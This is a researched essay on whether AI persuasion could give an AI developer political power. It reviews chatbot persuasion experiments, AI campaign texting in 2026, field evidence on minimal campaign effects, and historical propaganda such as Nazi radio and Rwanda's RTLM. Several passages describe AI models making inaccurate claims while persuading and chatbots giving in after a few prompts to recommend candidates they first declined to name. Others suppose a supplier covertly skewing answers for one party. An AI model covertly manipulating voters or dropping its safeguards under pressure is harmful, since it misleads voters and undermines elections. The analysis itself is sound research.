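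| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were probably the same size but differed in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. An update that OpenAI had not presented as a persuasion upgrade affected persuasiveness more than an estimated hundredfold increase in computing power. If the trend for computing power continued and nothing else changed, another ten points would require about two million times as much computing power.

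The researchers trained the second model in the table on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, at least matching the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download this model, and it needs little computing power.

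These results weaken the assumption that whoever leads in AI will lead by a similar margin in persuasion. Rivals a year or two behind may be able to buy or train a system that is nearly as persuasive. Data may be the leader's best chance of staying ahead, because a company that could observe which conversations changed its users' minds could train on far more of them than the researchers collected. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that privileged access to such methods could concentrate power further. They estimate that combining the best options they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

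Personalisation helped surprisingly little. The models were given each listener's initial opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results make the tailored nudges in Kastner's scenario seem less powerful, but an assistant with years of someone's messages would have much more information about them than these models had.

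Argyle and colleagues saw no clear persuasive benefit from interaction, but in the much larger British experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same issue.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across all the British conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on information and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

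However, falsehood did not appear to make the models more persuasive. Models told to make up facts made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. Models seem to make more mistakes as they try to supply more facts. A persuader therefore need not be at a disadvantage for being honest, though carelessness with facts does little to reduce its influence on listeners who cannot spot the errors.

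### Presidential candidates and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a presidential candidate are harder to move than opinions about policy. In a companion study in *Nature*, also from December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the American conversations raised support for the candidate the chatbot argued for, Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, by two to three points on a 100-point scale. The 2,306 American participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

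*Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about one in ten voters in Canada and Poland went from not supporting the AI's candidate to supporting them, compared with one in 25 in the United States. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, probably because Americans knew much less about the law on psychedelics than about Trump and Harris. If so, an AI leader would find it easier to change minds about an obscure treaty than about a president.

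Average effects also combine supporters and opponents, who differ in how far they can move. Someone who already strongly favours a candidate has little room to move. The December studies often found shifts of ten points or more among opposition voters, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026).

The election experiments also support the idea that facts persuade. In one trial, telling the chatbots not to use facts and evidence cut their effect by about half. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to be factual. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month.

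Myers and Rosenbluth report that a chat was roughly four times as persuasive as a television advertisement from recent presidential elections, but the figure for advertisements came from earlier experiments with other participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chats and videos more directly as part of two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven AI models. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

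Chen and colleagues had planned the same test for an increase in the minimum wage, but a fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they substituted an adjusted result from their earlier work, 5.9 points for the video against 13.6 for AI. That earlier work, with an older version of Claude, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models may well be more persuasive.

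A chat also requires much more effort from a voter than an advertisement does. The median conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote more than 600 words. An advertisement can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot. The next section examines how many votes real campaigns change.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared models from four leading AI companies, all released within about five months of one another, and found that some were more persuasive than others. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7.

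The same experiment gives mixed evidence that more facts make AI more persuasive. Instructing the models to use information raised Claude's average effect across both issues from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but listeners who were urged to do something, such as call a representative, shifted more. The researchers did not assign these styles at random, and a chatbot may urge action mainly when a listener is already starting to agree. Still, the number of claims seems to explain the gap between AI and human debaters better than it explains the differences among recent AI models.

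### From opinions to actions

Opinions influence politics only if people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and child poverty. Participants who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

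Conversations averaging seven minutes increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to donate to the organisation behind the petition. These are large effects for a short chat, though signing a petition takes little effort and people could do it immediately afterwards.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected, but a direct comparison of strategies also showed different effects on opinions and signatures. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change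 opinions, but it increased signing the least of the eight strategies. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the AI combine all the methods.

The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, but produced most of its additional signatures among people who already supported it. Persuasion and mobilisation are thus partly separate skills. An actor that wanted protests or calls to legislators could therefore ignore opponents and concentrate on inactive sympathisers, and a poll might show no change in opinion during such a campaign.

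The donation contest fits this account. The researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, a strategy they had chosen to prompt action. The AI's large lead over the canvassers therefore does not show that making more claims about an issue would move people to act.

### Attention outside a paid survey

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, but few voters set aside 14 minutes to let a stranger try to change their mind. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

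Low reach would greatly reduce the effect on overall opinion. If 2% of an electorate had one such conversation and shifted by 13.9 points, average opinion across the whole electorate would move by 0.28 points, and about 0.04 points would remain at the ten-month follow-up. Reach could be much higher if persuasion took place inside an assistant that people already used for other things. A later section covers experiments with biased assistants.

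All the conversations took place in text. Humans might do better face to face, where they can build rapport and the AI could not deliver its claims so quickly. This advantage may be small, since earlier research found political videos only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing.

The persuaders and listeners were also strangers. Someone the listener already trusts, such as a friend, a doctor or a party leader, might be more persuasive than both the debaters and the AI. An AI assistant could eventually have the same advantage with someone who has relied on it for years.

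Each listener in these experiments heard only one side, but in an election the other party would have its own advertisements, activists and AI. In theoretical models, an informed opponent reduces what a persuader can achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rented their AI from the same company, that company could favour one of them by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An AI leader could gain influence this way without running its own campaign.

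### Persuasion in developers' risk frameworks

AI companies and regulators disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious dangers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for managing dangerous capabilities, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would address the risk through its rules on how customers may use its products and how its models should behave. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

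The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most powerful models. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code's definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, so it also applies to an AI that misleads a minister.

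## Why political campaigns change few votes

In American general elections, campaign advertisements, letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations change almost nobody's choice of candidate. Political scientists call this the "minimal effects" finding. It rests on experiments with real campaigns and is strong evidence against the idea that a leader in AI could quickly gain political influence by persuading ordinary voters.

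### Experiments on real campaigns

A field experiment measures a campaign's effect by randomly choosing which voters it contacts and comparing them with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 studies by other researchers with nine of their own. Most of the 49 were field experiments. The average effect of contact in the last two months before a general election was zero. Their best guess from the 40 older studies was that a campaign persuades one in every 800 voters it contacts, and the most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

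Few of the older studies had measured the effect of personal contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran experiments with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. Its staff first recruited voters by post for an online survey on dozens of subjects, so that the voters would not connect the survey with the canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters and talked about the candidates at some doors, chosen at random, and about something else at the others. Both groups consisted of people who had answered the door, so later surveys could show whether hearing about the candidates had changed anyone's mind.

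The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it, a simple form of the tailoring that AI chatbots offer. Across all the studies of personal contact in the last two months of a campaign, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

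Television advertisements do little better. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they recruited a new sample and showed some people current advertisements and others a car insurance commercial. On average, an advertisement shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, a difference that could be due to chance. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, and in closely contested and safe states.

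However, these experiments showed people only one advertisement, which a pollster once compared to testing the effect of potato chips on health by feeding people a single chip. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an entire campaign instead. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 on online advertisements against Donald Trump in five contested states. It targeted two million voters it thought were persuadable. It withheld the advertisements from a random group of about 290,000 and delivered an average of 754 to each of the others.

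Turnout in the two groups differed by 0.06 percentage points. The advertisements raised turnout by 0.4 points among voters who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. With 100,000 voters of each kind, that would add 700 votes to Biden's margin if everyone who voted chose the candidate they leaned towards. Voting records show who voted but not for whom, so the experiment could not detect people who switched candidates. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided this problem by comparing the Democratic vote share across precincts. They too found a small effect, though the advertisements they tested had appeared only about 1.1 million times.

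### Early gains that disappear

Campaigns often persuade people early on. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) studied the opening months of Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign for governor of Texas. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio, and the researchers randomly set the start date and volume of the television advertising in each media market. Support for Perry rose in telephone polls, but the gain disappeared within a week.

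Kalla and Broockman compared this with three other experiments that measured effects more than once. The figures below are in percentage points. Only those in the first column of results are clearly different from zero.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to election day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, governor of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
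| Letters, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature in Washington | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

One explanation is that voters have heard little from anyone early in a campaign, so a message can briefly draw their attention to one consideration. By the last weeks, voters have learned almost everything they care to know from the news and the opposing candidates, and most return to their usual party.

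The effects of AI persuasion also fade, so an AI would do best to talk to people just before they vote. But that is when human campaigners have the most trouble persuading anyone.

### Where campaigns do persuade

Campaigns have clearer effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label. In Philadelphia, the estimated effect was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, about a month and a half after the conversations, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support for a candidate in the officially nonpartisan state Supreme Court race by about 9 points. Their effect on the governor's race was smaller and might have been due to chance.

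Few voters know much about a judge, which probably makes them easier to persuade, as does the missing party label. Conversations with AI likewise changed opinions much more on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs than on Trump and Harris. But Coppock and colleagues found that advertisements improved candidates' ratings no more during the presidential primaries than during the general election, so an obscure primary does not guarantee a large effect.

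Some voters are also mistaken about their own party's candidate. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position. Many of them did not realise that the Republican senator often opposed it. The group wrote only to the voters who shared its position, and support moved by 3.9 points. Kalla and Broockman consider such opportunities rare, partly because most people do not answer surveys. An AI assistant might not need the survey, because its users may already have told it what they think.

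Campaigns can also use experiments to find out which voters to approach. In North Carolina, a leaflet attacking the governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms seemed to win over black voters and put off white ones. Working America, which had not predicted this, removed many white voters from its list. In a separate summary of the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that targeting based on experiments gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. The later measurements did not come from randomised comparisons, so they are less certain. If they are right, an AI that could run and analyse thousands of small experiments might find many more such groups, unless most voters respond alike, as Coppock and colleagues' results suggest.

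Deep canvassing is another exception. The canvasser listens without judging, and both people talk about their own experiences. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested the method in Miami and found that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effect lasted much longer than that of an advertisement, but it concerned attitudes to a group of people rather than a choice between parties.

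Vector Political, a firm that runs AI text conversations for campaigns, says it has trained an AI to deep canvass, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The method may not transfer well to a chatbot, which has no life of its own to talk about and would have to leave out or invent its half of the exchange.

### What better AI would change

Party loyalty, inattention, opposing messages, the fading of persuasive effects over time and low reach could all keep campaigns from changing votes. Better AI would weaken some of these obstacles much more than others.

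**Party loyalty** is the main reason Kalla and Broockman give for the lack of effect. Americans' opinions on race and policy now match their party more closely than they used to, so a campaign has few arguments that would lead voters to abandon their party. An AI might find better arguments, and loyalty seems to reduce the effect of AI persuasion without eliminating it. In the chatbot experiments before the 2024 election, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, AFP reported in December 2025.

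But human canvassers also do well in chat experiments. In the contest described in the previous section, AI moved opinions on policy only about twice as far as professional fundraisers did. If AI were also twice as effective as human canvassers in the last weeks of a general election, the field estimate of 0.58 points would rise to about 1.2, or to 3.3 using the top of the confidence interval. The comparison is rough, because the fundraisers were discussing policies with paid participants rather than candidates with voters at home. Still, it suggests that an AI's survey results may greatly overstate what it could do in an election.

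**Inattention** cannot explain the failures in these experiments. The canvassers spoke to voters face to face, and when Coppock and colleagues showed people a campaign advertisement, more than 90% remembered seeing one. Outside experiments, inattention is a serious problem. Americans received some 15 billion political texts in 2022, or about 50 per phone, according to an estimate in Washingtonian's *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?* (2024). Cheap AI could make the problem worse if it lets every campaign hold more conversations, because voters may become less willing to reply.

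**Opposing messages** do not explain the failures either. An opponent can answer a campaign's advertisements, but it does not know which voters are in an experiment's control group, so its reply reaches the treatment and control groups alike. Silencing or outmatching the opponent would therefore not by itself turn a zero effect into a large one. But if AI does make conversations persuasive, opposition would matter, because two campaigns with similar systems could cancel out each other's gains. A capability lead would help most in that case, provided rivals could not rent a system nearly as good.

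The **decay** of a campaign's effects is partly a problem of timing and cost. Human canvassers must start early because they cannot visit everyone in the final week, whereas an AI can talk to thousands of people at once and return to them as often as they allow. Repetition may keep a message fresh, but Acronym's campaign repeated its message to each voter hundreds of times and had little effect on turnout. Reaching voters faster also doesn't solve the problem that they are hardest to persuade near the end of a campaign.

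AI can overcome **low reach** only if voters are willing to talk with it, as AI texting in the 2026 midterm elections illustrates. Low reach otherwise looks like the easiest obstacle for AI to remove, because an extra conversation costs so little.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Dozens of campaigns used AI to text voters before the November 2026 congressional elections. They gave chatbots approved material about the candidate, and the chatbots answered voters' questions, recorded what they cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. The technology was new. One firm, Convos, served only 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to serve more than 100 in 2026, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026).

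By late October, Vector Political had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations. These are the firm's own figures, which CBS News reported. If each text went to a different person, about 1.2% of the people it contacted had a conversation:

35,000 ÷ 3,000,000 ≈ 1.2%.

The firm's figures do not include how far the conversations moved anyone, so an estimate has to borrow a number from the chatbot experiments. Take 4 points per conversation, roughly the shift among Trump supporters. This is generous, since the average shift across American participants was two to three points. The average shift among everyone texted is then

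1.2% × 4 points ≈ 0.05 points.

If the conversations took place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasted, as in the American experiment, about 0.016 points would remain. If one in 25 people who talked to the firm's AI changed how they said they would vote, as in the same experiment, that would be 1,400 people across all the races in which the firm worked.

Some people probably received more than one text, which would make the share who talked larger than 1.2%. Marty Santalucia, a partner in the firm, told KERA News in July that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By that account, 0.5–2% of people have a long exchange, which would fit the 1.2% if the firm counts only longer exchanges as conversations. Even if 10% of recipients had a full conversation, the average shift would be only 0.4 points. The shift could also be smaller than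 estimated, because many of the conversations were not attempts at persuasion and people who choose to text with a campaign may already support it.

If each conversation moved a voter by 4 points, a campaign would have to talk to 25% of the electorate to move the average voter by one point. In a district with 300,000 voters, that means 75,000 people, more than twice as many conversations as the firm reported for the whole country. At a response rate of 1.2%, the campaign would have to text every voter about 21 times, and different people would have to reply each time. If only a third of the effect lasted until election day, it would have to talk to 75% of voters.

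| Share of voters reached | Shift per person needed to move the average by one point |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 83 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 25% | 4 points |
| 50% | 2 points |

A more skilful AI would do little to raise the response rate. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over once the voter answers. Even if an AI wrote the opening, it would have only a sentence or two to persuade the voter, among dozens of similar messages from other campaigns.

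### Close elections

Small effects can still decide close elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. If each point on the scale were worth a percentage point of the vote, an average shift of 0.05 points across that electorate would have moved just under 3,000 votes. Coppock and colleagues make a similar point about advertising, and add that many small effects might accumulate over a campaign.

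An AI leader that wanted influence in several countries could wait for close contests and concentrate on them. But it could not know in advance which contests would be close, and the parties would spend most heavily on those contests too. It would also rely on the winner to do what it wanted after taking office. Helping a friendly candidate win is less valuable if she would have to respond to the same voters, courts and allies as her opponent.

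### Voters who ask a chatbot

The reach calculation changes if voters start the conversation. In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots to compare candidates for governor, check viral claims and research minor races that the news barely covered. Ordinary campaigning already works best in obscure contests like those minor races.

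About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by NPR. That is about a fifth of all adults. The survey asked about information in general, so the share who seek voting advice must be smaller. As an upper limit, if all of this fifth asked about an election and the assistant moved each person by 4 points, the average voter would move by about 0.8 points. On the same 4-point assumption, Vector Political's conversations would have moved the people it texted by an average of 0.05 points.

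The supplier of a popular assistant would have the reach that campaigns lack. It would not need to text anyone, and its users would already be paying attention. Many would ask it for advice while filling in their ballots, so the effect of its answers would have little time to fade before they voted. A rival with an equally persuasive model but few users would lack these advantages, so the number of users could matter more for political influence than a lead in capability.

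An assistant's influence in ordinary use is harder to estimate. In the chatbot experiments the AI argued openly for one candidate, but a supplier would probably have to be subtler to keep its users' trust. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that chatbots may select information that reinforces a user's existing leanings. Such a chatbot would make people more confident in their views without changing many votes, although it might affect turnout.

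Users can already get chatbots to recommend candidates. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published the day before the election, a reporter posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini produced lists of candidates. The lists matched the voters' stated preferences, so they were not attempts to change anyone's mind. A supplier that wanted to change votes could depart from those preferences for a few offices. A liberal voter would notice a conservative recommended for governor, but might not notice a poor match for comptroller or the state assembly.

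An assistant could also affect who votes. In October, researchers for Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. They judged that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in part of the testing. The researchers said a separate comparison through Anthropic's website gave similar results. Nothing suggests that the errors were deliberate, but a supplier that gave such answers only to one party's supporters could change an election result without changing anyone's political views.

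Other actors can try to reach the suppliers' users through the suppliers' own chatbots. NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages so that chatbots will find and repeat them. This requires no capability lead, and it works best when few other sources discuss a candidate. The supplier keeps the stronger position because it decides which sources its chatbot uses and can change that choice for all its users at once.

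## What state propaganda and foreign broadcasting achieved in the twentieth century

Many twentieth-century governments controlled the radio and the schools for years and could jail their critics. This gave their propaganda a much better chance of working than an American election campaign, which lasts a few months, faces opponents who answer back, and cannot punish voters who ignore it.

Scholars have long disagreed about how well state propaganda and foreign broadcasting worked. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), begins with the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in 1922 that ordinary citizens had little defence against skilled propagandists. In the 1940s, researchers followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that most became surer of their original views. For decades afterwards, most scholars assumed that mass communication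 changed few minds. Newer studies have found strong effects in some places, none in others, and in a few the opposite of what the broadcaster wanted.

### Measuring the effect of a broadcast

People choose what they listen to, which makes propaganda hard to study. If Nazi voters heard more Nazi radio than other Germans, the radio might have persuaded them, or they might have tuned in because they already agreed. Researchers therefore look for places where reception differed for reasons unrelated to politics. For example, a hill can block radio and television signals to one village but not to a neighbouring village with similar people.

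A government may also build its transmitters near its supporters. To allow for this, researchers adjust for each village's distance from the transmitter and compare villages within the same district. They check that reception is unrelated to things a broadcast could not have affected, such as altitude or distance from a main road.

DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced a common measure for such studies in *The Fox News Effect* (2007). The persuasion rate is the share of people who act as a message urges because they received it, among those who would not otherwise have done so. With two groups of towns, T with a strong signal and C with a weak one, the formula is

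persuasion rate = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0).

Here y is the share of people who behave as the message urges, e is the share who receive it, and y0 is the share who would have behaved that way without it. Researchers usually cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead.

Suppose 60% of people in the strong-signal towns hear a party's broadcasts, compared with 20% in the weak-signal towns, and the party wins 32% of the vote in the first group and 30% in the second. Another 40% of people heard the broadcasts and another 2% voted for the party, so hearing them raised support by 5 percentage points. About 30% would have voted for the party anyway, which leaves 70% to persuade:

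0.02 / 0.40 × 1 / 0.70 ≈ 7%.

A high persuasion rate can produce only a small change in overall behaviour. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by 1 percentage point. If only 10% of people received a letter and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%, meaning the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

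Jun and Lee show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual formula often overstates the true rate. It can err because people who listen only when the signal is good may differ from everyone else. In the example of the party's broadcasts, if 90% of these listeners, rather than 70%, would have voted for someone else without the broadcasts, the rate among them is 5.6%. The formula also measures only the net change, so a broadcast that attracts some people and repels as many others appears to have no effect.

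### Radio and schools in Nazi Germany

Until January 1933, the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, used the country's radio stations to broadcast news favourable to themselves. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January, and his government used the same stations to campaign for the election of 5 March.

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse access to radio. After the Weimar Republic introduced political news on the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where access was better. The effect reversed during the March 1933 campaign. Radio later helped the Nazis recruit party members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

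The reversal took about five weeks, which is good evidence that control of a mass medium can bring political influence quickly. But the Nazis had also gained control of the police and attacked opposing parties, and after the Reichstag fire in late February they suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. This terror also affected areas without radio, so it cannot by itself explain why areas with radio moved further, but it may have made people who heard the broadcasts take them more seriously.

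Hitler was one of history's most famous orators, but his in-person speeches seem to have won few votes. Selb and Munzert, in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), studied 455 of his public appearances between 1927 and 1933 and found that they had a negligible effect on Nazi results, except in the presidential run-off of April 1932, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. His record therefore offers little support for the idea that exceptional persuaders can win over nearly anyone.

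Nazi efforts to indoctrinate children had a much longer effect. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born in different decades. Those who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to give extreme anti-Semitic answers to a range of questions. The increase was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914. As children, they had Nazi teachers, but they also joined the Hitler Youth and saw Nazi films, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of school.

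A Chinese reform provides a cleaner test of schooling. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks in different years, so students of nearly the same age studied different material. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni et al., 2017) found that the new books gave students a more favourable view of how China is governed and made them more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that the books also changed behaviour was mixed.

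### Hate radio in Rwanda

In about a hundred days from April 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu extremists had founded a popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the year before. After they seized the government, they used RTLM to call for the extermination of the Tutsi.

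Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how the radio station RTLM affected participation in the Rwandan genocide across 1,065 villages. He used a computer model of the terrain to predict where its two transmitters could be heard, and measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Participation was 12–13% higher when reception covered an additional 23% of a village's area. A station that did not incite genocide had no such effect, which suggests that RTLM's content mattered, not just access to radio.

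Across the country, he attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10% of those prosecuted. Its effect on organised militias was proportionately larger:

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Number attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individual | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |

Of the 22,000 militia participants, he attributed only 6,000 to reception in their own village and the other 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few influential local people, who then recruited others face to face. A message that reaches few people can therefore have a large effect if they can organise others.

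RTLM also made clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. Soldiers and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Some listeners may have acted out of fear or greed without believing anything RTLM said about Tutsis.

The fullest case against the estimate is Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). Danning mainly objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. The signal covered only 10% of the median village's area, but Rwandans listened in bars and at neighbours' houses and may have carried radios to fields on higher ground. One militia member listened to RTLM on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. What people heard may therefore have differed much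 less between villages with good and bad reception than the terrain model implies.

This objection makes the figure of 51,000 less certain, but it doesn't mean the figure is too high. If people in villages with bad reception also heard the broadcasts, comparing them with people in other villages could understate RTLM's influence.

Danning also cites research that gives RTLM a smaller role. Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them, and that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Nyseth Brehm compared communes, which are larger than villages, and found no significant relationship between RTLM coverage and the amount of killing. Yanagizawa-Drott had avoided comparing communes because they differed in other ways that affected the violence. Coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and the rebel army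 that ended the genocide was advancing, so a comparison of communes could easily hide an effect.

Danning removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model, and the model predicted prosecutions in villages outside the sample just as well as before. This is a reason to doubt that radio had an effect, but a cause that accounts for a tenth of participation might improve such predictions too little to notice.

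Even if the estimate is right, it comes from a country where the state was already organising mass murder. Straus argued that radio messages matter only within a wider context of violence, and Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove this. All the villages he compared were in that context, so the comparison cannot show what effect RTLM would have had without it.

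### Broadcasts from abroad

An AI leader seeking influence in another country has more in common with a foreign broadcaster than with a government using propaganda at home, because a foreign broadcaster usually cannot silence competing sources or arrest people who disagree. The four best-known studies of foreign broadcasting each found a different result.

West German television seems to have made East Germans more content with communist rule. Most of them could watch it, but hills and distance kept the signal from the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller analysed formerly secret surveys from the regime's last years. People who could watch Western programmes were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment. Regional differences in applications to leave the country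 supported this finding. According to Danning, another study found no connection between access to West German television and protests against the regime.

BBC broadcasts strengthened the resistance in occupied Italy. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci and colleagues, 2020) estimated their effect using sunspots, which affect how well radio signals travel over long distances and so made BBC reception vary from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war. Better reception led to more resistance violence against the German occupiers and their Fascist allies. The broadcasts helped people coordinate but had no lasting effect on their motivation. Many Italians already hated the occupation, and Allied armies were advancing up the peninsula.

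Two other studies compared places with better and worse reception to study broadcasts across hostile borders. Many Croats near Serbia listen to Serbian public radio, mostly for its non-political programmes. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues found that Croatian villages with good reception gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti. A laboratory experiment also found that listening to Serbian radio made Croats more hostile to Serbs. The station was addressing listeners in Serbia, not Croats, so the study shows how a message can backfire when it reaches an unintended audience.

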